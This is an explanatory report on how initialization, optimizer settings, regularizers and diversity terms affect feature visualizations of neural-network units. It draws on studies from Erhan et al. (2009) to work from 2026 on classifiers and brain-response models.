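# How initialization and optimizer settings shape what feature visualizations appear to show

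## What a feature visualization is and which choices produce it

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly ones that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and an optimization program builds an image to activate that part as strongly as possible. Researchers then interpret the image as showing what the part detects. For example, an image full of eyes and snouts suggests that the part detects animal faces. The method dates from 2009, and researchers were still using it in 2026, including on models that predict brain activity and classifiers of cancer tissue.

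Changing the program's settings can change the image even when the network stays the same. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue classifiers, lists the optimization settings, the network's architecture and its learned parameters among the factors that determine the result.

### Changing an image to raise an activation

A network receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, using weights set during training. A neuron is one place in a layer where a number is computed, and its activation is the number computed there for a given image. Convolutional networks, which most of this research uses, repeat the same small calculation at every position in the image. The neurons that share a calculation form a channel.

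*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) studied a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 activations. Channel 151 of that layer (conv5_151) responds to human and animal faces. The network learned this from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, even though none of the classes is "face".

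"Unit" means whatever part of the network a researcher visualizes. It can be a single neuron, a channel, or a class output, which is the network's final score for a class such as "gorilla". It can also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. *SALVE* (2025), for example, visualized features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activations as combinations of a few features.

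To raise a unit's activation, the program needs to know which way to change the image. The gradient supplies this: for every number in the image, it gives the rate at which the activation would change if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Activation maximization, the usual way to make a feature visualization, keeps the weights frozen and adjusts the image instead. The program computes the gradient, moves the image a short way along it and repeats, a procedure called gradient ascent. Yosinski and colleagues wrote one round of it as

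x ← r(x + η∇a(x))

Here x is the current image, a(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and ∇a(x) is the gradient. The step size η (eta) sets how far the image moves. The regularizer r then makes the image slightly more like the kind the researcher wants, for instance by blurring it. The arrow means the result replaces x for the next round.

Other papers express the regularizer as a penalty R(x) and maximize a(x) − R(x). The operator r is more general because some useful operations, such as setting faint pixels to zero, need not correspond to any penalty. A natural-image prior is a regularizer derived from real photographs, through their statistics or through a trained image generator.

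The rule leaves much open. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives an unusually full list of settings, so its method is a convenient example.

| Choice | What it settles | Setting in Olah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Which activation a(x) should rise | Usually a whole channel |
| Starting image and seed | The image before the first step | Random noise |
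| Step size η | How far each step moves the image | 0.05, with the Adam optimizer |
| Number of steps | When the program stops | 2,560 |
| Regularizer | Which kinds of image the process favours | Random shifts, rescaling by up to 5% and rotation by up to 5 degrees at every step |
| Parameterization | The coordinates in which the image changes | Fourier frequencies, with colours decorrelated |

The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so the same seed gives the same noise. A restart is another run for the same unit with the same settings and a new seed. Adam is a variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step for each coordinate to its recent gradients. Fourier frequencies describe an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, whereas the ordinary parameterization lists its pixels. The random shifts act on the copy of the image that enters the network, so strictly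 they belong inside a(x) and not in r, but they affect the result in the same way.

The choice of objective can also produce patterns that a reader could mistake for a property of the unit. When the program maximizes a whole channel, neurons all over the image contribute, and the picture fills with copies of the same motif, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out. Forty eyes in a channel's picture are therefore no evidence that the channel responds specifically to large numbers of eyes. For class outputs, the network converts its raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a program told to raise the probability of "gorilla" can succeed by lowering the scores of every other class. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximized the raw score for this reason.

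Regularizers also affect how the image looks, often by design. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) penalized bright pixels, among other things, "to promote dark backgrounds", so a dark background in those pictures reflects the penalty. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), which studies models that predict brain responses, held the image's average brightness and contrast fixed because the best-scoring image was otherwise blank.

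Researchers accept such side effects because the unregularized alternative is usually worse. Depending on the starting image, it can produce high-frequency noise or an adversarial example. High-frequency noise changes sharply from one pixel to the next and looks like nothing to a person, yet it can activate a unit strongly. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, although the network now gives it a quite different label. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports that plain gradient ascent often ends in meaningless patterns when it starts from random noise, and easily yields an adversarial example when it starts from a real photograph.

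### One peak or two

In one simple case, the starting image does not affect the final image. The unit in this case is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the image by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so that a(x) = w·x. Making the image brighter would raise this sum without limit, so r rescales the image after every step to a fixed norm ρ (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the method, rescaled its images this way.

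The gradient of a linear unit is w everywhere. Any image is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to it. Each step adds ηw to the first part and nothing to the second, and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. The share at right angles therefore eventually shrinks toward zero, and the image approaches ρw/‖w‖, the weights scaled to the permitted norm. No other image of that norm has as high an activation. With two pixels, weights (3, 4) and ρ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5, whether the run starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3, or at (0, −1), where it is −4. The only exception is a start pointing exactly opposite to w, because rescaling after a small step returns the same image. Random noise will almost never start there.

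Units deeper in a network are not linear, and their activation can have several peaks. An "image" consisting of a single number x is enough to show what follows from that. Let

a(x) = max(1 − |x + 1|, 1.5 − |x − 1|)

This function has a peak of height 1 at x = −1 and another of height 1.5 at x = 1, with a valley between them at x = −0.25. Each peak is a local maximum, meaning that no small change to x gives a higher value, though an x farther away might.

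One run starts at −0.5 and another at 0, both with steps of 0.1 and no regularizer. Both begin with an activation of 0.5. The first climbs left and stops at −1, while the second climbs right and stops at 1. Neither result shows that the other peak exists. A local maximum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a procedure reaches it. For small steps, the border between the two basins lies in the valley.

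The step size can change which peak a run reaches from the same starting point. From −1.4, steps of 0.1 reach the peak at −1 after four rounds. A first step of 1.5 jumps over that peak and the valley and lands at 0.1, on the slope of the other peak, and smaller steps from there lead to 1. If the step stays at 1.5, x alternates between 0.1 and 1.6 and never settles. Stopping early can also give a result that is not a peak. After two steps of 0.1 from −1.4, x is at −1.2, where the activation is 0.8.

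A change of coordinates can have the same effect as a larger step. If x = 4u and the program adjusts u, the slope with respect to u is four times as steep, and each change in u moves x four times as far. A step size of 0.1 therefore moves x as far as a step size of 1.6 did before. From −1.4 the run now lands at 0.2 and goes on to the right-hand peak, although the function and the step size haven't changed. With real images, a new parameterization stretches some directions and not others, which changes the relative sizes of the basins.

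Adding a regularizer, here a penalty of 0.6·max(x, 0), lowers the right-hand peak from 1.5 to 0.9 and leaves the left-hand peak at 1, so −1 becomes the best answer. A run from 0 still climbs to 1, because the penalty makes the slope there gentler but doesn't reverse it. The penalty changes which image a researcher would keep after several restarts only if the score for choosing among them includes it. If the researcher ranks them by activation alone, the input at 1 still ranks first.

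Settings also interact. If the penalty is replaced with an operator that shrinks x by 10% after every step, a run from 0 with steps of 0.1 settles at 0.9, close to the peak. With steps of 0.05, it settles at 0.45, because each step climbs half as far but the shrinking rate is still 10%. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes this interaction in a real network. With a lower step size, decay and blurring had a much stronger effect, and for many classes the network's confidence in the finished image never reached 99%.

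The same paper gives evidence that real units have many local maxima. Every run began at the average ImageNet picture plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range, about one grey level. Different draws of this noise led to different final images for the same class, but each image did not necessarily reveal something new about the class output. For example, two local maxima may show the same face in different places. If the unit responds equally to both, the shift is an invariance, a change to the input that leaves the activation almost unchanged. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that the layout differs on every run, while Nguyen and colleagues write that different random starts often converge to similar results. Both can be true, because Nguyen and colleagues may be describing similarity in what the images show, not in how it is laid out.

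### Four kinds of claim

Whether any of this matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from the image. We can distinguish four kinds of claim, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest, with names coined for this report. Using conv5_151 again as the example, suppose a run has produced an image with something like a face in it.

The activation claim is that this particular image strongly activates conv5_151. Anyone can check it by passing the image through the network and measuring the activation. If the activation is high, the claim holds regardless of which seed or regularizer was used to make the image, but an image of pure noise may also activate conv5_151 strongly.

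The content claim is that the unit responds to a kind of thing visible in the image, in this case faces. It depends on a person's judgment of what the image shows, and it holds only if the face, rather than a texture that came with it, raises the activation. The brain-response study that fixed its images' brightness does not make this claim. The researchers write that their images show which image statistics the model associates with each brain area, but do not show that the model represents faces or scenes as categories.

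The exclusivity claim is that conv5_151 responds to faces and little else. No number of face-like images can prove this, because the channel's activation could have a second peak that no run has reached. A second response is easy to miss, as conv5_2, another channel in the same layer, shows. The nine photographs that activated it most suggested that it detected dog faces, but Yosinski and colleagues found that it also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of their webcam. The optimized images were a better guide than the photographs in that case, since the flowers are partly visible in them.

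The natural-behaviour claim is that the image shows what drives the unit on ordinary photographs. This claim calls for caution because optimization can push a response far above the level that photographs produce. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) maximized a model's predicted response for a face-selective area of the brain, and their images produced a prediction about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. An image that takes the response so far outside its normal range may work through the same features as a photograph or through different ones. For conv5_151, the best evidence on this claim comes from photographs and a live camera.

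In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues drew similar distinctions for neurons that respond to curved lines. They separated causality (the curve itself excites the neuron, not something correlated with it), generality (many sorts of curve excite it) and purity (the neuron has no meaningful second function). Purity is close to exclusivity as defined above. They also asked whether the images that excite a neuron most represent its behaviour at lower activations.

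The two-peak function shows why they might not be. Suppose all ordinary inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.5, where the activation increases steadily with the input. A researcher whose only run ended at −1 would be right about the activation at that point, but wrong about which direction increases the activation across all ordinary inputs.

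## Nine random starts that gave nearly the same image

The 2009 technical report that introduced activation maximization also contains the first test of whether the result depends on the starting image. For each unit, Erhan and colleagues ran the method nine times from different random noise, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a unit three layers deep is a complicated function of its input and could have more than one peak.

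### The networks and the procedure

The experiments used two kinds of network, neither of which needs labels for training. A deep belief net is a stack of layers trained one after another. Each layer models the probability of the data it receives, so the finished stack can generate new examples. A stacked denoising autoencoder is also trained layer by layer, but each layer learns to restore a corrupted input, here one with some values set to 0 or 1 at random.

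One dataset held 2.5 million greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, which a program had produced by stretching and bending a smaller collection. The other held 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels.

Every run began with an image whose pixels were independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. After each gradient step, the program rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset's examples, and it stopped once the activation was hardly rising. The activation was the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant, before the S-shaped sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid preserves order, so the raw sum and the sigmoid's output peak at the same images, but the gradient of the raw sum does not shrink as the output approaches 1. The researchers chose the step size that seemed to give the highest activation,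 and one value worked for all the units in a layer. The rest of the procedure involved no chance, so any difference between runs had to come from the starting image.

The nine runs usually produced the same pattern, and their final activations were also close. The evidence is mostly visual, though. Erhan and colleagues printed four examples per dataset, all from the autoencoder's third layer, and gave no numbers for the activations or for the similarity of the images. Their wording also varies. They write in the introduction that a maximum was found consistently for "all" the starts tested, but in the results section they write "most".

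They suggested that either they had been consistently lucky or the response of such a unit tends to have a single peak, at least in networks trained on these data.

### How far nine runs support a single peak

Nine runs can agree by luck even if the unit has a second peak. Suppose the second peak's basin of attraction contains 10% of the possible starts. The chance that nine independent runs all miss it is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the basin contains 25% of the starts, the chance is still about 8%. At 95% confidence, nine agreeing runs rule out only a second basin that contains roughly 28% of the starts or more.

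The starts also resembled one another more than the word "random" suggests. Pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so each starting image was an even grey with noise on top. For two such images, taken as vectors, the cosine of the angle between them is close to the average product of two independent pixels divided by the average square of one:

(1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75

That is an angle of about 41 degrees, whereas two noise images whose pixels average zero would be nearly at right angles. All nine runs started in the same region of the permitted images, so they could have missed a peak far from it.

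There is nevertheless a good reason to expect few peaks in these networks. Leaving out the constants, we can write the activation of a second-layer unit as

a(x) = v·σ(Wx)

where W holds the first layer's weights, v holds the unit's own weights and σ is the sigmoid. The gradient is then

∇a = Wᵀ(v ∘ s ∘ (1 − s)), with s = σ(Wx)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor s(1 − s) is the slope of the sigmoid. It equals 0.25 when a first-layer unit receives an input of 0, and it is still 0.20 at an input of 1. As long as the inputs stay in that range, the gradient points in roughly the same direction, Wᵀv, whatever the image. The unit then behaves almost like a linear one, which has a single peak among images of a fixed norm. At an input of 4 the slope is only 0.018. First-layer units that saturate like this drop out of the gradient, and because different images saturate different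 units, further peaks become possible.

Erhan and colleagues derived this gradient for another purpose, to relate activation maximization to an older method that draws a unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. They compared the two methods on second-layer units of the belief net trained on digits. The pictures shared some features, but the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of what activation maximization found. If the units were truly linear, the pictures would have matched, apart from differences due to the older method's use of only 100 filters per unit. So near-linearity probably explains some of the agreement among the random starts, but not all of it.

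A third method in the same report complicates the single-peak hypothesis. A deep belief net can generate examples, so the researchers could hold one second-layer unit at 1 and sample images from the network under that condition. For natural patches, the samples for a given unit were all of about one type, but for digits there seemed to be one or two types per unit, and the average sample sometimes looked like two digits superimposed. This is compatible with the nine runs, because sampling shows the range of inputs associated with an active unit, while activation maximization searches only for the input that activates it most. But a unit with one dominant optimized pattern could still help represent two different digits.

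### What to do when runs disagree

Erhan and colleagues foresaw that some units would have several local maxima and listed three ways to handle them: average the results, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all.

Averaging is the riskiest, since the average of two good inputs may not be a good input. In the two-peak function from the previous section, the average of the two peaks is 0, where the activation is lower than at either peak. With images, the average of a left-facing and a right-facing head may be a blur that the unit hardly responds to.

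For their main figures, the researchers kept the strongest of the nine results. This is a sensible way to find the best available input, and it supports the activation claim as well as any single image can, but it discards the evidence the other claims depend on. In the two-peak example, if starts are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the steps are small, about 44% of runs end at the lower peak. A researcher who keeps only the strongest result publishes the input at 1, and readers never learn that the other peak exists. Readers also can't tell whether the published pattern came from all nine runs or from one. When two different patterns have almost equal activations, a tiny difference determines which one is shown as representing the unit.

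The rule also makes the activation depend on the number of runs. The best activation from nine runs is at least as high as the first, and usually higher, so comparing two units or two methods is fair only if each had the same number of runs.

Showing every run avoids these losses, but it takes more space and leaves readers to judge which differences matter. A compromise is to rank the runs by activation and still print the lower-ranked ones. Erhan and colleagues did this for their few examples, and Bladon and Bent did it in 2026 for every brain area they studied.

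### Whether the pattern is specific to its unit

Nine runs could also agree because the pattern excites the whole layer. To test this, Erhan and colleagues fed each unit's optimized pattern to the network and measured the activation of the other units as well. They arranged the values in a grid with one row per pattern and one column per unit, and normalized them to remove the effect of units that respond to very many patterns. The high values lay on the diagonal, which pairs each pattern with its own unit, so the patterns were mostly specific to their units.

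This supports reading the pattern as characteristic of the unit, but it doesn't establish the exclusivity claim. The grid contains only patterns that the program found for some unit. If a unit also responds to a small loop, but no unit's optimized pattern is a small loop, the grid won't show that second response. Normalizing also removes information about how readily a unit responds in general, which is part of the exclusivity claim.

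The check sometimes gives worse results in larger models. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that an image optimized for one unit can activate another more strongly, and that an image made for the class "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Bladon and Bent's image for the visual area V3 produced a higher predicted response in the neighbouring area V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179).

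A footnote in the 2009 report matters for the natural-behaviour claim. The procedure fixed the norm of the image but let pixels leave the range of the data. Keeping them between 0 and 1 for the digit networks "produced worse results". Erhan and colleagues argued that this restriction might be unnecessary because they wanted something like a filter, a picture of the unit's weights, rather than a possible digit.

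A linear unit shows how the restriction could lose information. With weights (3, 1, −2) and pixels confined between 0 and 1, the input that activates the unit most is (1, 1, 0), which hides the difference between the two positive weights and the size of the negative one. The unrestricted pattern preserves both, but it also contains a negative pixel, which no digit image has. The nine runs thus agreed on inputs that the network may never have received, and Erhan and colleagues do not report whether the runs still agreed under the restriction.

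### From small patches to large classifiers

The same researchers found the first sign that the result might not generalize. When they enlarged the natural image patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, the optimization no longer converged to a single best pattern, and samples from the belief net split into many types. They attributed both failures to the greater complexity of the data. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew, but hoped that convolutional networks would help.

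A patch of that size has 400 pixels, while a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the input to a typical ImageNet classifier of the following decade, has 150,528 numbers. Convolution also adds local maxima that differ only in the motif's position. The absence of labels seems a less important difference, since Erhan and colleagues briefly mention that their runs also converged in networks after supervised training.

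Zeiler and Fergus (2013) described the method quite differently in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, writing that it "requires a careful initialization" and gives no information about a unit's invariances. The first remark fits poorly with the 2009 experiments, where plain noise had worked. They may have been drawing on experience with networks like their own, an eight-layer classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs, but they made the remark in passing while reviewing earlier work and reported no test of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image.

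The 2019 survey's contrary statement, that random starts often converge, rests on two works: the 2009 report, which used small networks, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), the survey authors' earlier study of a large ImageNet classifier. The 2016 study started from averaged photographs rather than noise, and whether different starts converged depended on the layer. Visualizations of hidden units in the two layers just before the class outputs often reached the same image from very different starts. For one of these units, an average of faces and an average of automobiles both led to something like a turtle wearing goggles. Visualizations of class outputs and of units in the convolutional layers mostly stayed close to the starting image.

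So neither source shows that noise starts usually converge in a large classifier, and the faint noise in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* was enough to change the final image for a class. Convergence should be tested for each network and each kind of unit.

Later work also points to sources of variation other than the starting image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports "similar yet different" images from six runs that shared the same initial noise. *ADAPT* (2026), which optimizes text for language-model features, found that runs from identical starts could end at quite different activations.

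Zeiler and Fergus's second remark, about invariances, applies even when every run agrees. Activation can fall steeply in some directions around the optimum and hardly at all in others, and the optimal image does not show which. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* measured how the activation curves around the optimum, then moved the image in the directions where it falls least. Zeiler and Fergus doubted that such a local approximation could capture the complex invariances of higher layers. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) reports strong invariances even in the early layers of a large classifier, where some units' responses hardly change when the light and dark bands of a pattern shift.

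## Units that respond to more than repeated runs reveal

A unit may respond to other images even when every restart produces the same pattern. Extra restarts make it less likely that every run has missed a second peak. But a unit may also respond almost equally to a wide range of images that all lie in one basin, and every run then moves past them to the same best image, however many restarts there are.

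### A cell that responds at every phase

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with cells from the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing in the mammalian brain. A simple cell responds to a small patch of light and dark stripes with a particular orientation, width and phase (the position of the stripes within the patch). A complex cell also needs the right orientation and width, but responds at any phase.

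In the energy model, an idealized account of complex cells, a cell adds the squared outputs of two striped filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees. For a patch with phase φ, the outputs before squaring are proportional to cos φ and sin φ. Because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the activation is the same at every phase. Restarts can reveal this invariance because the gradient favours no phase, so different starts can end at different phases.

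Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools several simple cells with different preferred phases. The pooling is slightly uneven, so the cell responds most to one phase, but its activation stays above 80% of the maximum at every phase. When Cadena and colleagues independently optimized six images for a model cell of this kind, four converged on the single most exciting image.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose the activation at phase φ is

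a(φ) = 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ

The complex cell's response never falls below 0.8 at any phase, but its slope is zero only at 0 and 180 degrees, and gradient ascent carries every start except exactly 180 degrees to 0. A hundred restarts would therefore agree as well as six. Activation maximization also yields one striped patch for a simple cell, so the two cells get the same picture even though they do different things. An exclusivity claim based on the complex cell's picture ("stripes in this position and little else") would miss the cell's defining property, which is that it responds strongly to stripes at every phase.

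### Optimizing a set of images together

To find the whole range, Cadena and colleagues optimized a batch of n images at once, all starting from noise. They maximized

L = Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ minᵢ≠ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term adds up the unit's activations for the images in the batch. The second is a natural-image prior, where P(x) is the probability that PixelCNN++, a network trained on small photographs, assigns to an image. The researchers set the prior's weight α to 0.0005 after looking at some results. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, weighted by λ. The distance d compares the images' activations in the convolutional layer just before the unit, not their pixels.

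They made each image exactly as large as the neuron's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it. They maximized that single neuron instead of its whole channel because the repeated motifs in a channel's picture would hide whether a neuron responds only in one place.

With λ = 0, the batch is equivalent to n separate runs. The researchers tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and for each unit kept the largest λ at which the batch's average activation stayed above a threshold. For the complex cell, the threshold was 80% of the maximum, and the resulting phases were spread evenly around the full circle. Larger values of λ made the images so different from each other that some no longer excited the cell well.

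The last term uses the minimum distance because a batch with duplicates can still have a high average distance. Suppose a unit responds equally to a bar at any position from 0 to 1, and the batch has four images. Two copies at each end have an average distance of 0.67 over the six pairs, while four evenly spaced bars average 0.56. Maximizing the average would produce duplicates at the two ends and nothing in between. The minimum distance is 0 for the duplicates and 0.33 for the even spacing, so maximizing it would spread the bars across the range.

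Cadena and colleagues make this point with phases, where the contrast is weaker. If distance means the angle between two phases, the average distance between pairs is 108 degrees both for six images split evenly between two opposite phases and for six evenly spaced images. The average is still a poor choice because it gives no reason to prefer images that cover the full range.

A finite batch also leaves gaps. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to produce an image for every value of an angle z, so that a full rotation of z gives a continuous loop of images that excite a neuron. They applied it to a model of 100 neurons in macaque V1, and the loops were consistent over five seeds. When they showed the loops to a second model of the same neurons, with a different architecture, the average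 activation was 89% of that produced by the second model's own loops. Because a loop has only one dimension, the method in this form can miss a neuron's tolerance to several independent changes.

### Invariances in two image classifiers

Cadena and colleagues then tested VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, and raised the threshold to 90%. In the layer conv3_1, which has 256 channels, the diversity term increased the minimum distance at least twofold for every unit, and up to 100-fold, while reducing the average activation by no more than 10%. These units respond to a much wider range of images than separate runs had shown.

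The upper figure, a 100-fold gain, must be rare at best, because the histogram of these ratios that Cadena and colleagues published has an axis that ends at 25. The ratio also depends on how closely the separate runs agreed. If two of them ended at almost the same image, the starting distance is close to zero, so even a modest spread gives a very large ratio. An increase in distance from 0.1 to 10 is 100-fold and one from 5 to 10 is twofold, but the final batches are equally diverse.

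The researchers tested whether the third term might force images apart whatever the unit does, and whether any network built like VGG-19 might tolerate such changes. They repeated the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights, scaling activations and distances to equal 1 at λ = 0 in both networks. The units in the random network were substantially less invariant, with activation falling sooner as the images moved apart, so most of the invariance in VGG-19 comes from training.

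The diverse batches suggested two kinds of unit. One unit in conv3_1 responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position and orientation of the lines, as long as the spacing was right. Another responded to a circular shape that could vary in size and colours but had to be in the lower half of the unit's receptive field. Cadena and colleagues call the first kind texture detectors and the second kind shape detectors.

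They measured the difference in two ways. For texture, they optimized an image twice as large as the receptive field to give the unit a high average activation over all crops, then compared that average with the activation for the diverse batch. Texture detectors kept a high activation, but shape detectors lost much of theirs. For shape, they averaged the pixels of each of the 15 pairs of images in a batch of six and restored the usual norm. Averaging two grids with lines in different places destroys the grid. But averaging two striped edges with the same orientation and width produces another such edge with an intermediate phase, so the averages still excited the shape detectors. Averaging the results of several runs, one of the options Erhan and colleagues considered, is therefore less risky for some units than for others.

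Across many layers, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. But some neurons in the brain seem to combine the two properties. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, adapted the batch method to mouse V1, using a network trained to predict each neuron's responses. Many neurons responded to any crop of a certain texture in one part of the receptive field, but needed a fixed pattern in the rest. When the researchers filled the whole field with texture crops and showed the images to the mice, the neurons responded only 31% as strongly as they did to the original diverse images. With texture in one part and the fixed pattern in the other, they responded 86% as strongly.

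Cadena and colleagues also examined ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, which has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. They studied early layers whose receptive fields were about as large as those in VGG-19. At the 90% threshold, the batches were less diverse on average than those for VGG-19, and almost no unit was a texture detector, though many tolerated local changes in shape. Both networks had learned from the same photographs and classified them about equally well. How much restarts miss when they agree therefore depends on the network.

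Failing to find an invariance does not show that none exists. Cadena and colleagues also applied their method to a model of monkey V1, saw only simple and complex cells, and inferred that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. Bashiri and colleagues later grouped their 100 macaque neurons into five clusters. Two matched simple and complex cells, but another contained neurons that responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes to them. Bashiri and colleagues could not rule out that recording artefacts produced the smaller clusters, although every cluster included neurons from both monkeys.

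### A dog's head or fur

The batch method can also change what a unit seems to detect. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also called InceptionV1. The ordinary visualization of unit 143 in the middle layer mixed4a shows eyes and edges that curve downward, which suggests that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues optimized several images with a diversity term, some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

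Their diversity term measures difference in another way. For each image, it builds a table, the Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ,ᵧ Aᵢ(x, y) Aⱼ(x, y)

Here Aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). The entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The term then lowers the cosine similarity between the tables of different images, summed over all pairs. Because the table sums over positions, moving an eye from left to right hardly changes it, but replacing the eye with plain fur does. The term therefore suits deciding between eyes and fur, but would be poor at finding phase invariance. Because it sums over pairs, it also has no specific safeguard against duplicates.

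Olah and colleagues warn that the pressure to make images different can introduce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes. This matters for unit 143 because eyes are the feature in question. An eye in one of the diverse images may be there only because it makes that image unlike the others. An image without eyes is better evidence if it activates the unit strongly, because it then shows that the unit doesn't need them. Readers can't check this, since the article doesn't report activations for individual images. The spoon can't be an artifact of the diversity term, because it was produced without one. It rules out the claim that the unit responds only to dogs, but it doesn't show that the unit responds only to fur-like texture. A fuller test would compare the unit's activation for fur without a face with its activation for a face without fur.

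A more recent study shows how much the measure of distance affects which images a search finds. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, studied 77 class outputs of ResNet-50. For each, they took a highly exciting image and searched for others as far from it as possible that kept the activation close to the original. They repeated the search with ten seeds. When they measured distance in pixels, the images differed mainly in brightness and contrast. When they measured it in a middle layer, texture and colour changed, and in a deep layer, the search produced new viewpoints or several copies of the object. The class outputs tolerated all these changes, but a researcher who used one measure would have seen only some of them.

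Monkey neurons pose a problem similar to unit 143's. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used a neuron's firing to guide two image generators at once, one that tends to produce textures and another that tends to produce whole objects. For a site in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, one search ended at a brown curved surface and the other at a bird on grass. The two kinds of image evoked similar firing rates, and the bird's neck contained a similar curved edge. Someone who had seen only the second search might have called the site a bird detector. Across all their recordings, the evidence for shared local features is weaker than this example suggests. Image pairs from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites.

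### Cats, foxes and cars

The diverse images in these examples share a feature, such as fur or a curved edge, but for some units they do not. The diverse images for unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars, so calling it an animal-face detector would leave out a large part of its behaviour. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and reports that no known feature explains all three.

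Another GoogLeNet unit, number 9 in mixed5a, responds to several types of ball. A picture of one type would suggest too narrow a response, but "it responds to balls" could still be a good summary. Unit 55 has no such summary, so an accurate description has to list its separate responses. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong units to interpret. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) pursued this idea in the early layers of the same network. Its sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into features with more uniform responses, and also revealed features that were not visible in individual neurons.

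Restarts on a polysemantic unit don't always produce similar images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualized channels of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images in a series of steps. One channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Another gave butterfly-like shapes at one step, but noise that changed with the seed at others. Restarts are more useful for a channel like the second, because the differences between runs give the researcher a reason not to rely on any one picture. They don't show what the channel responds to, and it would be a mistake to treat differences between noisy runs as an invariance.

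### How much activation an image may lose

A diversity term makes the images more varied but lowers their activation, and with a large enough weight it could admit almost any image to the set. There is no agreed limit on how much activation the images may lose. Cadena and colleagues required them to keep 80% for the complex cell, because they knew the range of its responses, and 90% for the classifiers, a threshold they chose by looking at the images. Ding and colleagues used 85%. The diverse images of Tausani and colleagues lost 34% of the activation on average, which they describe as a minor drop.

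The result also depends on whether the limit applies to each image or to the batch average. For the earlier cell with activation 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ, if every image must reach 90% of the maximum, only phases within 90 degrees of the best one qualify, and the cell seems to tolerate half the circle. If only the batch average must reach 90%, evenly spaced phases pass exactly, and the cell seems to tolerate the whole circle. An average can also hide a failed image. Five images at 100% and one at 40% average 90%, although the sixth may not be evidence of tolerance. Ding and colleagues avoided this by requiring every image to reach 85% in their model.

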